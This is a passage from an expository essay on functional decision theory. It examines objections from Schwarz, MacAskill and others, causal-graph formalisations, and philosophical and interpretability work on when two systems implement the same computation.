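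This is a fair defence of using FDT in the standard examples, because most people who accept logical graphs would draw the same one for identical twins and would leave out the arrow to eye colour. They may well disagree about the independently written opponent, and a rule is most needed in cases like that.

### Schwarz's objection

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published objections he had raised as a referee of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. One is that they never explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes on the supposition that a function has a different output. Philosophers understand fairly well what it is to suppose that a particular event at a particular time went differently. But the claim that FDT outputs "take both" in a certain problem is not about any particular time or place, and Schwarz knows of no good model for supposing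 that such general claims are true, even when they are possible.

He asks what an agent may hold fixed. Suppose FDT recommends one act in the problem she faces today and another in a different problem. When she supposes that FDT gives a different answer today, does its answer to the other problem stay the same? If it doesn't, she may choose an act today because of the advantages of choosing a different act in the other problem.

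Equation (4) has a separate variable for each set of inputs, which suggests that the other answer can stay the same. But one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples requires several answers to change together. Fiona would gain $1,000,000 from getting fit, which takes a few dozen visits to the gym, and each visit she skips is worth $1,000 to her. They argue that she will go, because this week's decision resembles next week's and she should assume that she will decide both the same way. Suppose getting fit takes 40 visits. If all 40 decisions change together, going is worth $1,000,000 and skipping is worth $40,000. If only this week's decision changes, and she expects to skip the other visits, going leaves her with $39,000 and skipping with $40,000. Next week she will have different memories and therefore different inputs, so her graph has a different variable for next week's decision, and nothing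 in equation (4) connects it to this week's.

Schwarz uses a similar connection against FDT. A man is deciding whether to have a child, and knows that having one would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So according to Schwarz, FDT recommends that he have the child. A defender could reply that the father had different beliefs, so his choice came from different inputs and need not change with the son's. But by the same reasoning, Fiona could skip the gym. It is unclear what FDT recommends in either case until someone specifies how similar the inputs must be.

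### Causal decision theory also starts with a graph

A defender of FDT can answer that CDT has the same gap, since equation (3) also takes a graph as input. Soares and Fallenstein consider CDT underspecified too. An accurate model of a computer has variables for its transistors, and none of these is "the act." Combining them into one variable loses information that may matter, for example if some choices take so much computation that the machine overheats.

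The answer is correct about the form of the two equations, but someone who doubts a causal graph can often test it. To find out whether the sprinkler affects the rain, she can toss a coin each morning to decide whether to turn the sprinkler on, then record the weather. The coin toss removes any influence of the season on the sprinkler, so if it rained more often with the sprinkler on than off, or the reverse, over enough days, that would be evidence of an arrow from the sprinkler to the rain.

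Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for non-causal kinds of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this gap, and write that equation (4) "rests on shakier philosophical foundations" than equation (3). They call it perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and are unsure whether Pearl's framework allows a satisfactory solution.

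An experimenter could try the coin method on the identical twins in the prisoner's dilemma, rewriting one twin's program so that it cooperates when the coin lands heads. The other twin, whose program she has left alone, would act as before, so she would find no arrow between the twins. A causal decision theorist would also draw none. A defender of FDT will object that she gave one twin a new function when she should have changed the output of the function they share, but no experimenter can make that change. She could instead give both twins a range of other inputs and check that they always agree. This would be good evidence that they compute the same function, in which case Yudkowsky and Soares's definition makes both acts depend on it. The test would not help with the opponent who agrees with the agent only 80% of the time, because the definition does not cover partial agreement.

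An agent who is unsure which graph is right can divide her probability among several. Levinstein and Soares give general versions of both CDT and FDT in which she calculates an act's value under each graph and averages the results, weighted by the graphs' probabilities. Suppose Fiona does this for the two graphs in the table above. Taking only B is worth $979,000 more than taking both if the arrow is present and $1,000 less if it is absent, so she should take only B if her probability for the arrow is above 1 in 980. A follower of CDT can revise such probabilities by experiment, but Fiona needs some other reason to put hers above or below 1 in 980.

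Kocurek thinks that probably no single graph or ordering of impossible worlds works in every case. He suggests tailoring them to particular applications, and perhaps having artificial agents learn which ones earn them the most across a range of typical problems, though he would still prefer an account of how agents should assign probabilities to counterpossibles. Learning could distinguish the two predictors. If an agent faced each of them many times and changed her habits along the way, she would find that Newcomb's predictor stopped filling box B once she habitually took both boxes, while the predictor who looks at eyes carried on as before. But she would be learning how her habits affect later predictions, which is an ordinary causal effect that CDT already recognises. CDT and FDT disagree about a choice that she makes after the predictor has left.

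## Three things one might set: the act, the algorithm an agent runs, or the function's output

What a machine does depends on which program it holds and on what that program outputs. An agent's act depends on the same two things. Let m be her physical make-up, meaning whatever in her brain or circuits determines which function she computes, and let fₘ be that function. In a situation x,

act = fₘ(x).

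To consider a different act, she can set the act itself and disregard this equation, as CDT does. She can also change m so that she computes another function, which only requires a different brain or program. Or she can leave m alone and set the value of fₘ(x), as FDT does, though a different value would require different mathematics.

Salamon (2009), in the blog post *Decision theory*, described three kinds of agent that apply Pearl's do-operator to different things. The first sets its action. The second sets its "innards," meaning the physical circuitry between its senses and its acts. The third, a "timeless" agent, sets the output of the abstract computation it carries out.

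In Newcomb's problem, the agent that sets its action takes both boxes. The agent that sets its innards takes only B, because the predictor has scanned them and different innards would have led to a different prediction. The timeless agent also takes only B. Salamon distinguishes the last two agents with a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who has never examined them. The timeless agent cooperates if it thinks the opponent is likely enough to be running the same algorithm. The agent that sets its innards cooperates only if having cooperative innards would physically cause the opponent to cooperate.

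Yudkowsky and Soares object that setting the act is no less strange than setting the function's output, because it means imagining that the agent does one thing while her decision function outputs another. Schwarz replies that when causal decision theorists ask what would happen if she took one box, they imagine that her decision function also outputs "take one box." On his account, causal decision theory already allows a small change in the agent along with the change in her act, but one that comes too late to affect the prediction.

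### The copy's dilemma under each intervention

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between identical agents, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose a technician has loaded program 1, which outputs "defect" in this dilemma, into both the agent's machine and her copy's. Another program, program 2, outputs "cooperate."

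If the agent sets her act to "cooperate," the copy still runs program 1 and defects, so she gets 0. She would get 1 by defecting. If she instead supposes that her own machine runs program 2, she still gets 0, because the copy still runs program 1. But if she sets the output of program 1 to "cooperate," both machines cooperate, because both run program 1, and she gets 2.

The technician could also have loaded program 2 into both machines at the start. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the best program depends on when someone chooses it. Once the copy exists, anyone who can reprogram only one of the two agents and wants it to do well should make it defect, but someone writing a program that will play against a perfect copy of itself should make it cooperate.

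The table gives the value of each option when the agent does not know what program 1 outputs and thinks the copy will cooperate with probability p if left alone.

| What she sets | What changes | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her act | Her act | 2p | 2p + 1 |
| Her make-up, after the copying | Her program and her act | 2p | 2p + 1 |
| The original program, before the copying | Both programs and both acts | 2 | 1 |
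| The output of the function both compute | Both acts | 2 | 1 |

An agent who sets her innards therefore has to choose when the change happens. A reply under Salamon's post applies this to a predictor that looks only at the colour of a dot on each person's forehead, much like the predictor that looks at eyes. The agent might still take only B if she imagines the change happening before the predictor worked out which colours go with which choices, and if her innards influenced the cases it learned from. If she imagines a later change, she takes both boxes. An agent who sets a function's output does not have to choose a time, because a function's output is the same at all times.

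Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, intervenes on make-up for a different purpose, which is to assess decision theories. He includes a variable for the theory an agent follows and sets it to the same value for a whole population, as education or public policy might. In the copy's dilemma, this intervention would affect both players, so each would get 1 if everyone followed CDT and 2 if everyone followed EDT. A teacher whose pupils will all play against their copies therefore has a reason to prefer EDT. A causal decision theorist can agree and still defect when she plays, since she cannot change the theory her copy follows.

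### Mechanised causal graphs

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) formalises the difference between setting an act and setting the rule behind it. In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable has an extra parent called its mechanism. The mechanism's value is the rule by which the variable responds to its other parents.

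In the garden example, the sprinkler's mechanism is the gardener's habit of running it more often in the dry season. A passer-by who turns the sprinkler on sets the sprinkler for that day. If she instead persuades the gardener to run it on half of all days, whatever the season, she sets the mechanism, and seeing the sprinkler on is no longer evidence about the season.

The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, or policy. In Newcomb's problem, the policy has arrows to the act and to the mechanism behind the prediction, so it plays the same role as the predisposition in the earlier graph. Setting the policy therefore changes both the act and the prediction.

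MacDermott and colleagues find that "intervening on my policy" is ambiguous when the agent faces a copy. In their version of the dilemma, both players have the same source code, and each player's machine compiles it into a policy. An intervention could change how the code compiles in the agent's machine only. The copy's policy then stays the same, and the shared source code explains why the two policies normally match. Or the intervention could change how this code compiles on every machine, in which case the copy's policy changes too. They call a graph that represents the first kind of intervention causal and one that represents the second logical-causal, which is a logical graph with mechanisms added.

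They then classify decision theories by two features. The first is whether the agent conditions, intervenes in a causal graph, or intervenes in a logical graph. The second is whether she chooses an act in light of what she has observed ("updateful") or a whole policy without conditioning on her observations ("updateless"). This gives six theories. Besides Newcomb's problem and the copy's dilemma, they consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills B only if it expects the agent to take only B when she sees that it is full.

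| Theory | Method | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Copy's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act | Only B | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Sets the act in a causal graph | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Sets the act in a logical graph | Only B | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the policy | Only B | Only B | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Sets the policy in a causal graph | Only B | Only B | Defect |
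| FDT | Sets the policy in a logical graph | Only B | Only B | Cooperate |

(For simplicity, they have FDT select a whole policy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version it selects the output for the agent's present observations.)

Updateless CDT takes only box B in Newcomb's problem but defects against a copy, as does Salamon's agent that sets its innards. Intervening on the policy instead of the act gives FDT's answer in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor examined the agent, but not against a copy, whose policy is not an effect of the agent's own. To get cooperation with a copy by intervening, the agent needs the logical arrows.

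The classification also shows what each kind of agent would have to learn. For EDT, an experimenter can watch similar agents and record what they do and how they fare. For CDT, she can assign acts to such agents at random, if the predictor cannot foresee the assignments, and for updateless CDT she can assign policies at random. For FDT, she would need to know what would happen if a piece of code compiled differently everywhere, and MacDermott and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say how an agent could find this out, even in principle.

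When two players are copies of one original, an experimenter can partly solve this problem by choosing the original at random before copying it. The results will show that players do better when the original cooperates. But she would be measuring a physical effect of the original program. The experiment also requires an original, so she would have nothing to vary if two programmers who had never met happened to write the same program.

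MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It requires only observed correlations between policies and outcomes, and it agrees with FDT in all three columns of the table. They think the two theories diverge only in problems like the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider ill-defined. The substitution is reasonable for someone who mainly wants agents that do well against predictors and copies, but Yudkowsky and Soares would give up more by accepting it, because they use the smoking lesion to argue that FDT improves on EDT.

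### Supposing that one ran a different algorithm

Kocurek suggests that most agents can follow FDT without supposing anything impossible. His argument concerns an ambiguity in the phrase "the agent's decision algorithm," similar to one in "the number of planets." The solar system has eight planets. Eight could not have been odd, but the number of planets could have been, since there could have been nine. "Eight" is a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing in every possible world. "The number of planets" is non-rigid, because it refers to however many planets there are.

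Suppose the agent computes a function f, and f selects "take only B." If "my algorithm" is a rigid name for f, then "my algorithm selects 'take both'" could not have been true. If the phrase means whichever algorithm she runs, the sentence would have been true if she had run an algorithm that selects "take both." Kocurek proposes reading FDT non-rigidly. The agent then compares her options by asking what would happen if whichever algorithm she runs selected each of them. She could have run other algorithms, so these are ordinary counterfactuals.

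His main reason is that people rarely know which function they compute. Someone who has never heard of f has little use for asking what would follow if f had a different output. An agent's uncertainty about her own algorithm should affect her expected values, and it does under the non-rigid reading. Schwarz had asked a similar question in his referee's report. He saw no reason why an agent should not simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, whether or not such an agent follows FDT.

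Yudkowsky and Soares intended the rigid reading. In their account, the agent asks, "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?" rather than what would happen if she used another process.

Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that an agent may have no say in which decision procedure she implements, though she has a say in what it outputs. They use this distinction to defend Newcomb's problem against the charge that it rewards irrationality. On the non-rigid reading, the agent compares options by imagining that she had a different procedure, even though she may have no say in which one she has. Kocurek could answer that she imagines this only to evaluate her options, just as an FDT agent changes a variable in her model without changing any mathematics.

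The two readings coincide for an agent who meets a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let f again be the function she actually computes, and fₘ whichever function she would be computing. Write P(A || B) for the probability she gives to A when she supposes, counterfactually, that B. The condition is

P(fₘ = f || fₘ selects a) = P(fₘ = f || f selects a) = 1.

Under this condition, the agent is certain that she would still be computing f, whether she supposes that her algorithm, whichever it is, selects a or that f in particular selects a. Consider an agent who runs program 1, which outputs "defect." She supposes that whichever program she runs outputs "cooperate." By the condition, she is certain that she would still be running program 1, so in her supposition program 1 outputs "cooperate," which is impossible. Conversely, if she supposes that program 1 outputs "cooperate,"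 she is certain that she would still be running it, so in that supposition her program outputs "cooperate." Given a few modest assumptions about how suppositions work, each outcome has the same probability under both suppositions.

Kocurek thinks that few people meet this condition. Someone might meet it after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, and so might a decision theorist who is certain she would follow her favourite theory whatever it recommended. An artificial agent that can read its own source code could more plausibly meet it, and such agents were the original reason for developing FDT.

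However, reading the code is not enough. An agent who knows that she runs program 1 can still suppose that she runs program 2, just as someone who knows that the sprinkler is on can suppose that it is off. Counterfactual Robustness requires her to keep her program fixed while she supposes that its output is different. She may want to do this to work out what this program should return, because imagining a different program would not address that question.

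Under a common principle about counterpossibles, Daniel Nolan's Strangeness of Impossibility Condition (1997), every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible one. An agent who knows her own code and supposes, contrary to fact, that her program cooperates must give up either a fact about her machine or a fact of mathematics. Only the first choice keeps her supposition possible, so under this principle she should imagine having a different program before she imagines different mathematics. Kocurek notes that Counterfactual Robustness violates the principle.

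### When the copy or the prediction came first

Kocurek says that the non-rigid reading gives the answers FDT's defenders want in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion problem and *Death in Damascus*. He does not discuss the copy's dilemma. He also leaves open how to interpret counterfactuals, because he thinks the choice won't affect his argument. But the choice does affect the answers to these problems when the copy or the prediction already exists, because "if I ran a different algorithm" does not specify how long the agent would have been running it.

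People usually evaluate a counterfactual by keeping the past as it was for as long as possible. On that approach, the agent's algorithm changes just before she chooses. By then the copy already has its program and the predictor has left, so she defects and takes both boxes, as under CDT. Neal (2026) defends these choices in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the participant starts deliberating after the boxes have been filled and is free to reconsider whatever she thought before. He rejects Spohn's view that her decision was already latent when the predictor examined her, because people do reconsider and reach quite different conclusions.

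Neal makes an exception for a predictor that simulates the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, she cannot tell whether she is the simulation or the real participant. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of one half and cares about what the real participant receives. If she is the simulation, taking only B puts $1,000,000 in the box. If she is the real participant, taking only B costs her $1,000. Taking only B is then worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both, so CDT recommends it even when she sets only her act. The same uncertainty does not change CDT's recommendation in the copy's dilemma, because whichever player she is, her act has no effect on the other's, and she still gains 1 by defecting.

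Alternatively, the agent can suppose that she had a different algorithm all along, including when the predictor examined her. Schwarz, who credits the point to Terry Horgan, allows that such a "backtracking" reading can become available when a predictor is highly reliable. He thinks the ordinary reading is much more natural when the predictor is less reliable.

An agent might divide her probability between the two. Let q be the probability that, if her algorithm had been different, the difference would have gone back far enough to affect the copy or the prediction. In the copy's dilemma, cooperating is worth 1 more than defecting if the difference affects the copy and 1 less if it doesn't, so she should cooperate if q is above one half. The payoffs in Newcomb's problem are more lopsided, so there she should take only B if q is above 1 in 980, the same threshold as when Fiona was unsure which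 graph was right. If q is 10%, she would take only B and defect against her copy.

In the smoking lesion problem, an agent can go back too far. If she imagines whatever would have given her a different algorithm, she may imagine having been born without the lesion, and then she will refrain from smoking. She can avoid this by treating the supposition as an early intervention on her make-up, which cuts any arrow from the lesion to it. Smoking is then worth $1,000 more than refraining, as FDT's defenders want. The early intervention also gives their answer in Newcomb's problem. It does the same in the copy's dilemma if the intervention was on the original and the copying came later.

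In other cases, no intervention on the agent's make-up can come early enough. Kocurek describes Death as working from a book, written in advance, that lists where each person will die. If the book is older than the traveller, no intervention on her make-up changes what it lists. She is then in the same position as a CDT agent choosing between staying and fleeing, because the more confident she is that she will take one option, the better the other looks. If she instead sets the output of her function, in a graph with an arrow from that output to the book, she stays in Damascus and has a peaceful last evening.

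The same difficulty arises with the two programmers who happened to write the same program. If one of the resulting agents had run a different program, the other would still have run its own, however early the difference began. On the non-rigid reading, each agent should therefore defect. On the rigid reading, both agents compute f, so both would have cooperated if f had selected "cooperate." The two acts change together only under that supposition, which is impossible.

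The non-rigid reading does better than the rigid one in Schwarz's example of the man deciding whether to have a child. If the man had run a different algorithm, his father's algorithm would have been the same, and the man would still exist. So he need not have a child to ensure that he exists, and he can avoid a miserable life. But the reading gives this answer for the same reason that it recommends defecting against the independently written program, which is that the other party's algorithm does not depend on the agent's make-up. Someone who wants the man to remain childless and the two programs to cooperate needs another way to distinguish the cases.

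## When two systems run the same computation

In the copy's dilemma, setting the output of program 1 changes what both machines do, because a technician loaded program 1 into both. Usually, nobody can tell an agent what another system computes. Whether the system is a brain, a predictor or unfamiliar hardware, she has to work out whether it computes her decision function before she can say what would change if her function's output were different.

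MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange between Soares and an anonymous correspondent, describes FDT as choosing the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm." In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, all instantiations of a *function* vary together. These standards differ because two algorithms can compute the same function. One calculator might add by carrying digits and another by counting up, and both would show 7336. Under either standard, the agent needs to know what makes a physical system an instance of an algorithm or function.

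### The rock that runs every program

Philosophers say that a physical system that runs a program *implements* it. On the simplest account, a system implements a program if its physical states can be matched to the program's states so that the two go through the same sequence. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that on this account practically everything implements practically every program.

His argument concerns finite automata, machines with a finite number of states and a table that gives the next state for each present one. One such automaton alternates between state A and state B. A rock lying in the sun has an exact physical state that changes all the time and never repeats. Suppose its states in six successive minutes are r1 to r6. If "A" means "r1, r3 or r5" and "B" means "r2, r4 or r6," the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does. The same method works for a run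 of any other automaton, because any label can be assigned to the rock's state in any minute.

If this were enough for implementation, every rock would run the agent's decision program. Her logical graph would need an arrow from her function's output to every rock, and she would have no idea what effects to expect in the rocks.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the mapping covers only what the rock actually did. An automaton's table also includes transitions from states it never enters and, if it takes inputs, on inputs it never receives. A calculator that shows 7336 would have shown 2 if someone had entered 1 + 1. If a cloud had covered the sun in the third minute, the rock would have been in a state other than r3, one the mapping doesn't label. Chalmers therefore required an implementation to match the automaton's counterfactual transitions as well as its actual ones.

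He also found this requirement too weak by itself. Suppose a system contains a clock that never repeats a reading and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. If each dial position stands for a starting state of the automaton and the clock counts the steps, each pair of dial position and clock reading can be labelled with the state the automaton would have reached. The labels then follow the automaton's transitions from every starting state, although the system only keeps time. Chalmers solved this by giving the automaton's states several components, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the physical system. The parts must affect one another as the program's rules specify, which a clock and a dial do not.

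### Matching one intervention with another

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, restate this idea using Pearl's interventions. They treat both the program and the physical system as causal graphs. The program's graph, H, has a few variables, and the system's graph, L, may have a great many. A map τ translates states of the system into states of the program, and a map ω translates interventions on the system into interventions on the program. The central condition is that

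τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In words, an experimenter can intervene on the system, let it run and translate the result, or she can translate the intervention first and run the program. She must get the same answer both ways. The program is then a *causal abstraction* of the system.

Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) also holds within the second. A natural algorithm compares the first pair and stores the result as B1, compares the second pair and stores the result as B2, and answers "yes" if B1 and B2 agree.

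Geiger and colleagues build a small neural network that implements this algorithm. For the first pair of inputs, x1 and x2, two units compute x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, with negative results replaced by zero. The units are therefore equal exactly when the inputs are the same, so under the mapping, B1 is "same" when they are equal. An experimenter can test the mapping by giving the network different objects for x1 and x2 and forcing both units to zero. The network should then produce the output it would if the objects were the same, as the algorithm does when she sets B1 to "same."

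This gives the agent a partial rule for her graph, which is to draw an arrow from a computation to each physical system that implements it. It also makes part of the graph testable. Nobody can change what a function outputs, but an experimenter can intervene on each machine separately to find out whether both implement the same algorithm. The agent would still have to assume that both machines would have behaved differently if the algorithm's output had been different.

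The result of the test depends on which mappings she allows. In networks that learn the task from examples, information about one comparison is usually spread over many units. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which no grouping of units in such a network matched the algorithm. The experimenters found a match after rotating the space of the units' values, which describes the same activity with different axes.

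A more permissive mapping can produce odder matches. For example, a circuit might compare the first pair and separately compute the final answer from all four inputs at once. No part of it compares the second pair, but the result of that comparison can be recovered from the other two values, because the two items in the second pair are the same exactly when the first comparison and the final answer have the same truth value. With this mapping, the circuit counts as implementing the three-step algorithm. But to do the equivalent of setting B1, an experimenter would have to replace both the first comparison and the rule for computing the final answer.

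### When the mapping does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, investigated what happens without any limit on the complexity of the mapping. They proved that any neural network then implements any algorithm for the task it performs, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
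- Every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough, and has enough layers in the right order, to fit the algorithm.
- The network already gives the right answers.

They also tested how easily such mappings can be learned. They trained small networks on the task with two pairs and compared three kinds of mapping: one that assigned individual units to the algorithm's variables, one that could first rotate the space, and a flexible non-linear one that was itself a neural network. To score a mapping, they transplanted the part of the activity that supposedly stored B1 from a run on one input into a run on another. The score was the percentage of trials in which the network then gave the answer the algorithm would give after the same transplant.

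With rotations, the score for the three-step algorithm fell sharply in the network's third layer, which suggests that the two comparisons are no longer stored separately there. With the non-linear mapping, the score was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex mappings scored over 80% even on untrained networks with random connections. One algorithm, which copied the first object and did everything else in a single step, stayed near 50% with all three kinds of mapping. Further tests suggested that even the non-linear mapping was not powerful enough for this algorithm.

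A second experiment used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The two smallest models never learned to do this. Yet the non-linear mapping perfectly matched untrained models of every size to an algorithm for the task.

An untrained model has no method for working out who received the gift, so the mapping must have supplied one. If the model's activity preserves enough information about the sentence, a powerful mapping can recover the sentence, work out the answer and produce whatever activity leads to that answer. Putnam's labels likewise supplied the computation attributed to the rock. When Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on names that were not in its training data, its score was low, so testing on new cases is one way to detect a mapping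 that computes the answer itself. They know of no principled limit on how complex a mapping may be, and recommend deciding case by case.

Geiger and colleagues accept the result and keep the permissive definition of implementation. They argue that an implementation claim explains something only if the mapping also helps to predict what the system will do on new inputs or after further learning, and that the right restrictions on mappings may depend on the system and on what the investigator wants to know. This view of explanation is sensible but awkward for FDT, because two investigators with different interests could accept different mappings. If an agent asked both which machines run her algorithm, their answers could lead to different graphs, and FDT could recommend a different action for each.

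FDT can avoid some of this trouble by using functions instead of algorithms. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues assumes that the network's answers are right under a fixed interpretation of its inputs and outputs. It therefore shows that a network's behaviour does not determine which algorithm it uses to compute a function. The function itself is ambiguous only if the inputs and outputs can be reinterpreted. An untrained Pythia model still completes the sentences wrongly, whatever algorithm a mapping can find inside it.

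### Calculators with the minus sign reversed

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that even the inputs and outputs have a correct reading. He imagines a calculator from a foreign land that works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. Given 6288 + 1048, it shows −7336. If the sign means there what it means here, the calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If people there use the sign for positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm and writes the answer differently. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which it "really" does. He concludes that whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm also depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation, so FDT does not determine whether the agent should take one box or two.

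A commenter on MacAskill's post replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a fixed relabelling turns either into the other. If the agent's simulation speaks French, "deux boîtes" corresponds to "two boxes," and the agent can compare the outcomes in which she and the simulation give the same answer.

A logical graph can represent both calculators without settling which algorithm the foreign one runs. The value of 6288 + 1048 has an arrow to each display. The structural equation for the ordinary display is "show the sum," and the one for the foreign display is "show the sum with the sign reversed." If someone sets the sum to 7337, the displays change to 7337 and −7337, whatever people in either country take the minus sign to mean. Similarly, suppose a predictor's machine lights a green lamp when its simulation takes only box B, and the lamp triggers a mechanism that puts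 the million in the box. The box would be full even if someone read green as "take both." The agent cares about which physical output goes with the money, and the wiring determines that.

But the relabelling has to work for many inputs. In a single choice between two acts, every program that picks one of them matches the agent under some relabelling. If the agent cooperates and the program does too, we keep the labels, and if the program defects, we swap them. Similarly, a broken calculator that always shows 7336 agrees with a working one on 6288 + 1048, and trying other sums shows that it is broken. Chalmers asked about transitions that never took place for the same reason.

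MacAskill says a defender of FDT might appeal to theories of implementation, but warns that most such theories let one physical process run many algorithms at once. If some process in the US economy happened to be isomorphic to the agent's algorithm, then supposing a different output would mean supposing a different economy, which seems irrelevant to a choice between boxes. Abram Demski, a researcher who defends theories like FDT, agreed in his reply that a successful account should not have this consequence. He added that he also needs facts about which computations are running because he thinks that whether an organism suffers depends on them, which gives a reason to look for an account of implementation without supplying one.

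The economy is less of a problem once the mapping is fixed in advance and has to work for a wide range of inputs, because an accidental match would then be an extraordinary coincidence. But if a bank had deliberately installed the agent's program to set its interest rates, a defender of FDT would want the agent to take those rates into account.

Physically identical machines are the easiest case. Any mapping that works for one also works for the other, so they run the same computation under any interpretation that treats them alike. MacAskill's argument is more serious when the machines differ and each needs its own mapping.

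### Copies in disguise

The dispute resumed in June 2026, when the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog repeated MacAskill's argument and added others. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that without an account of when two algorithms are the same, and of how a change in one would affect another, FDT is only "a collection of suggestions."

One reader replied that the calculators do run the same algorithm in the sense that matters, because knowing what one displays helps someone work out what the other displays. Because eye colour can also help someone work out a prediction, the reader restricted the claim to what the agent can deduce from an assumption about her own program.

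An agent and her twin are in a prisoner's dilemma, she in a red room and he in a blue one. Her program is written in C. His is written in an invented language that is the same as C except that the meanings of uppercase and lowercase letters are swapped. The two therefore have different source code and different observations.

The different observations are already a problem, because equation (4) has a separate variable for each set of inputs, as in the gym example. Unless something connects the "red room" and "blue room" variables, she should defect under FDT. Real twins never see exactly the same thing, so if the graph linked their outputs only when their inputs were identical, FDT would almost never lead to cooperation.

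The reader's agent connects the variables in three steps:

1. She assumes that her program outputs "cooperate" in the red room. There is then a record of every step by which it reached that output.
2. She exchanges "red" and "blue" throughout the record. The result is still a valid record, so the program also cooperates in the blue room when its opponent is in the red one.
3. She proves that translating a program from C into the other language never changes what it does. Her twin therefore cooperates too.

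If she assumes that her program defects, the same steps show that her twin defects. She compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. This argument shows how someone could justify an arrow between variables with different inputs, although equation (4) doesn't contain it. The second step requires that her program treat the two colours alike. If she disliked red rooms and her program took this into account, swapping the colours might turn a valid record into an invalid one.

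A copy is harder to recognize when someone has disguised it on purpose. Programmers *obfuscate* a program by rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. They might rename every variable, add thousands of useless steps and scramble the order of the rest. If the agent's opponent is an obfuscated copy of her, the two programs compute the same function, but she may be unable to tell.

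No general method would let her tell. By Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have that property or none do. Matching the agent's function is a property that only some computable functions have, so the theorem applies. Suppose a checker could always decide whether a program computes the agent's function. For any program M, we could build a new program that runs M, discards the result, and then does what the agent's program does. If M stops, the new program computes the agent's function. If M runs forever, the new program never returns anything, so it computes a different function. The checker could therefore determine whether any program M stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

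The theorem still allows the agent to recognise particular copies. If M only counts to ten, she can see that it stops. If every program is sure to stop and there are finitely many possible inputs, she could in principle run each program on every input and compare the outputs. But one of those inputs describes her present situation, and to test it she would have to run her own program to the end while still in the middle of running it.

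Putnam's argument casts doubt on whether there is a fact about which program a system runs, whereas Rice's theorem assumes that there is one and shows that no single method always finds it. An agent can therefore be logically uncertain about whether her opponent computes her function. If she thinks that his act does not depend on hers unless he computes it, she should again cooperate only if her probability that he does is above one half. If the disguise is good enough to keep her probability below that, she defects. The obfuscated copy, given equivalent information, does the same, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have got if both had cooperated.

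### Near-copies

Most programs and people that resemble an agent do not compute exactly the same function as she does. Soares and Fallenstein consider it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who is guaranteed to match the agent's act 90% of the time. The guarantee matters, as it does with the opponent who mirrors her act 80% of the time, because she could not learn from a record of past agreement whether he would still match her if she chose differently.

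Bentham's Bulldog considers two versions of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and asks whether the second would have given a different output if the first had. The answer should not depend on irrelevant similarities, such as whether they make similar jokes. It also cannot depend only on how strongly their choices correlate, since FDT is supposed to ignore some correlations. Bentham's Bulldog sees nothing else it could depend on, and concludes that FDT gives no answer even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

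Another candidate is how the programs reach their outputs. The blog post *Logical Correlation* describes a twin who differs from the agent only in having a slightly longer fingernail. His algorithm is strictly different from the agent's, but its internal states are almost the same, so she should still cooperate. Another program might reach the same output as she does by an entirely different process, so that a small change in the input would make the two diverge. She has little reason to think that its output would change with hers. In a comment on LukasM's *Algorithmic Similarity* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy made the related suggestion of comparing the whole histories of intermediate states that two programs go through on each input, to see whether they compute a function in the same way. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Doubrovinski, 2025) approaches the question through Kolmogorov complexity,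 the length of the shortest program that produces a given result.

These proposals base similarity on more than correlated choices, so Bentham's Bulldog is too quick to rule out an answer. But comparing internal states requires mapping one program's states to the other's, and the experiments with untrained networks showed how much a flexible mapping can find. Limiting the mapping's complexity would help, but someone would have to choose the limit.

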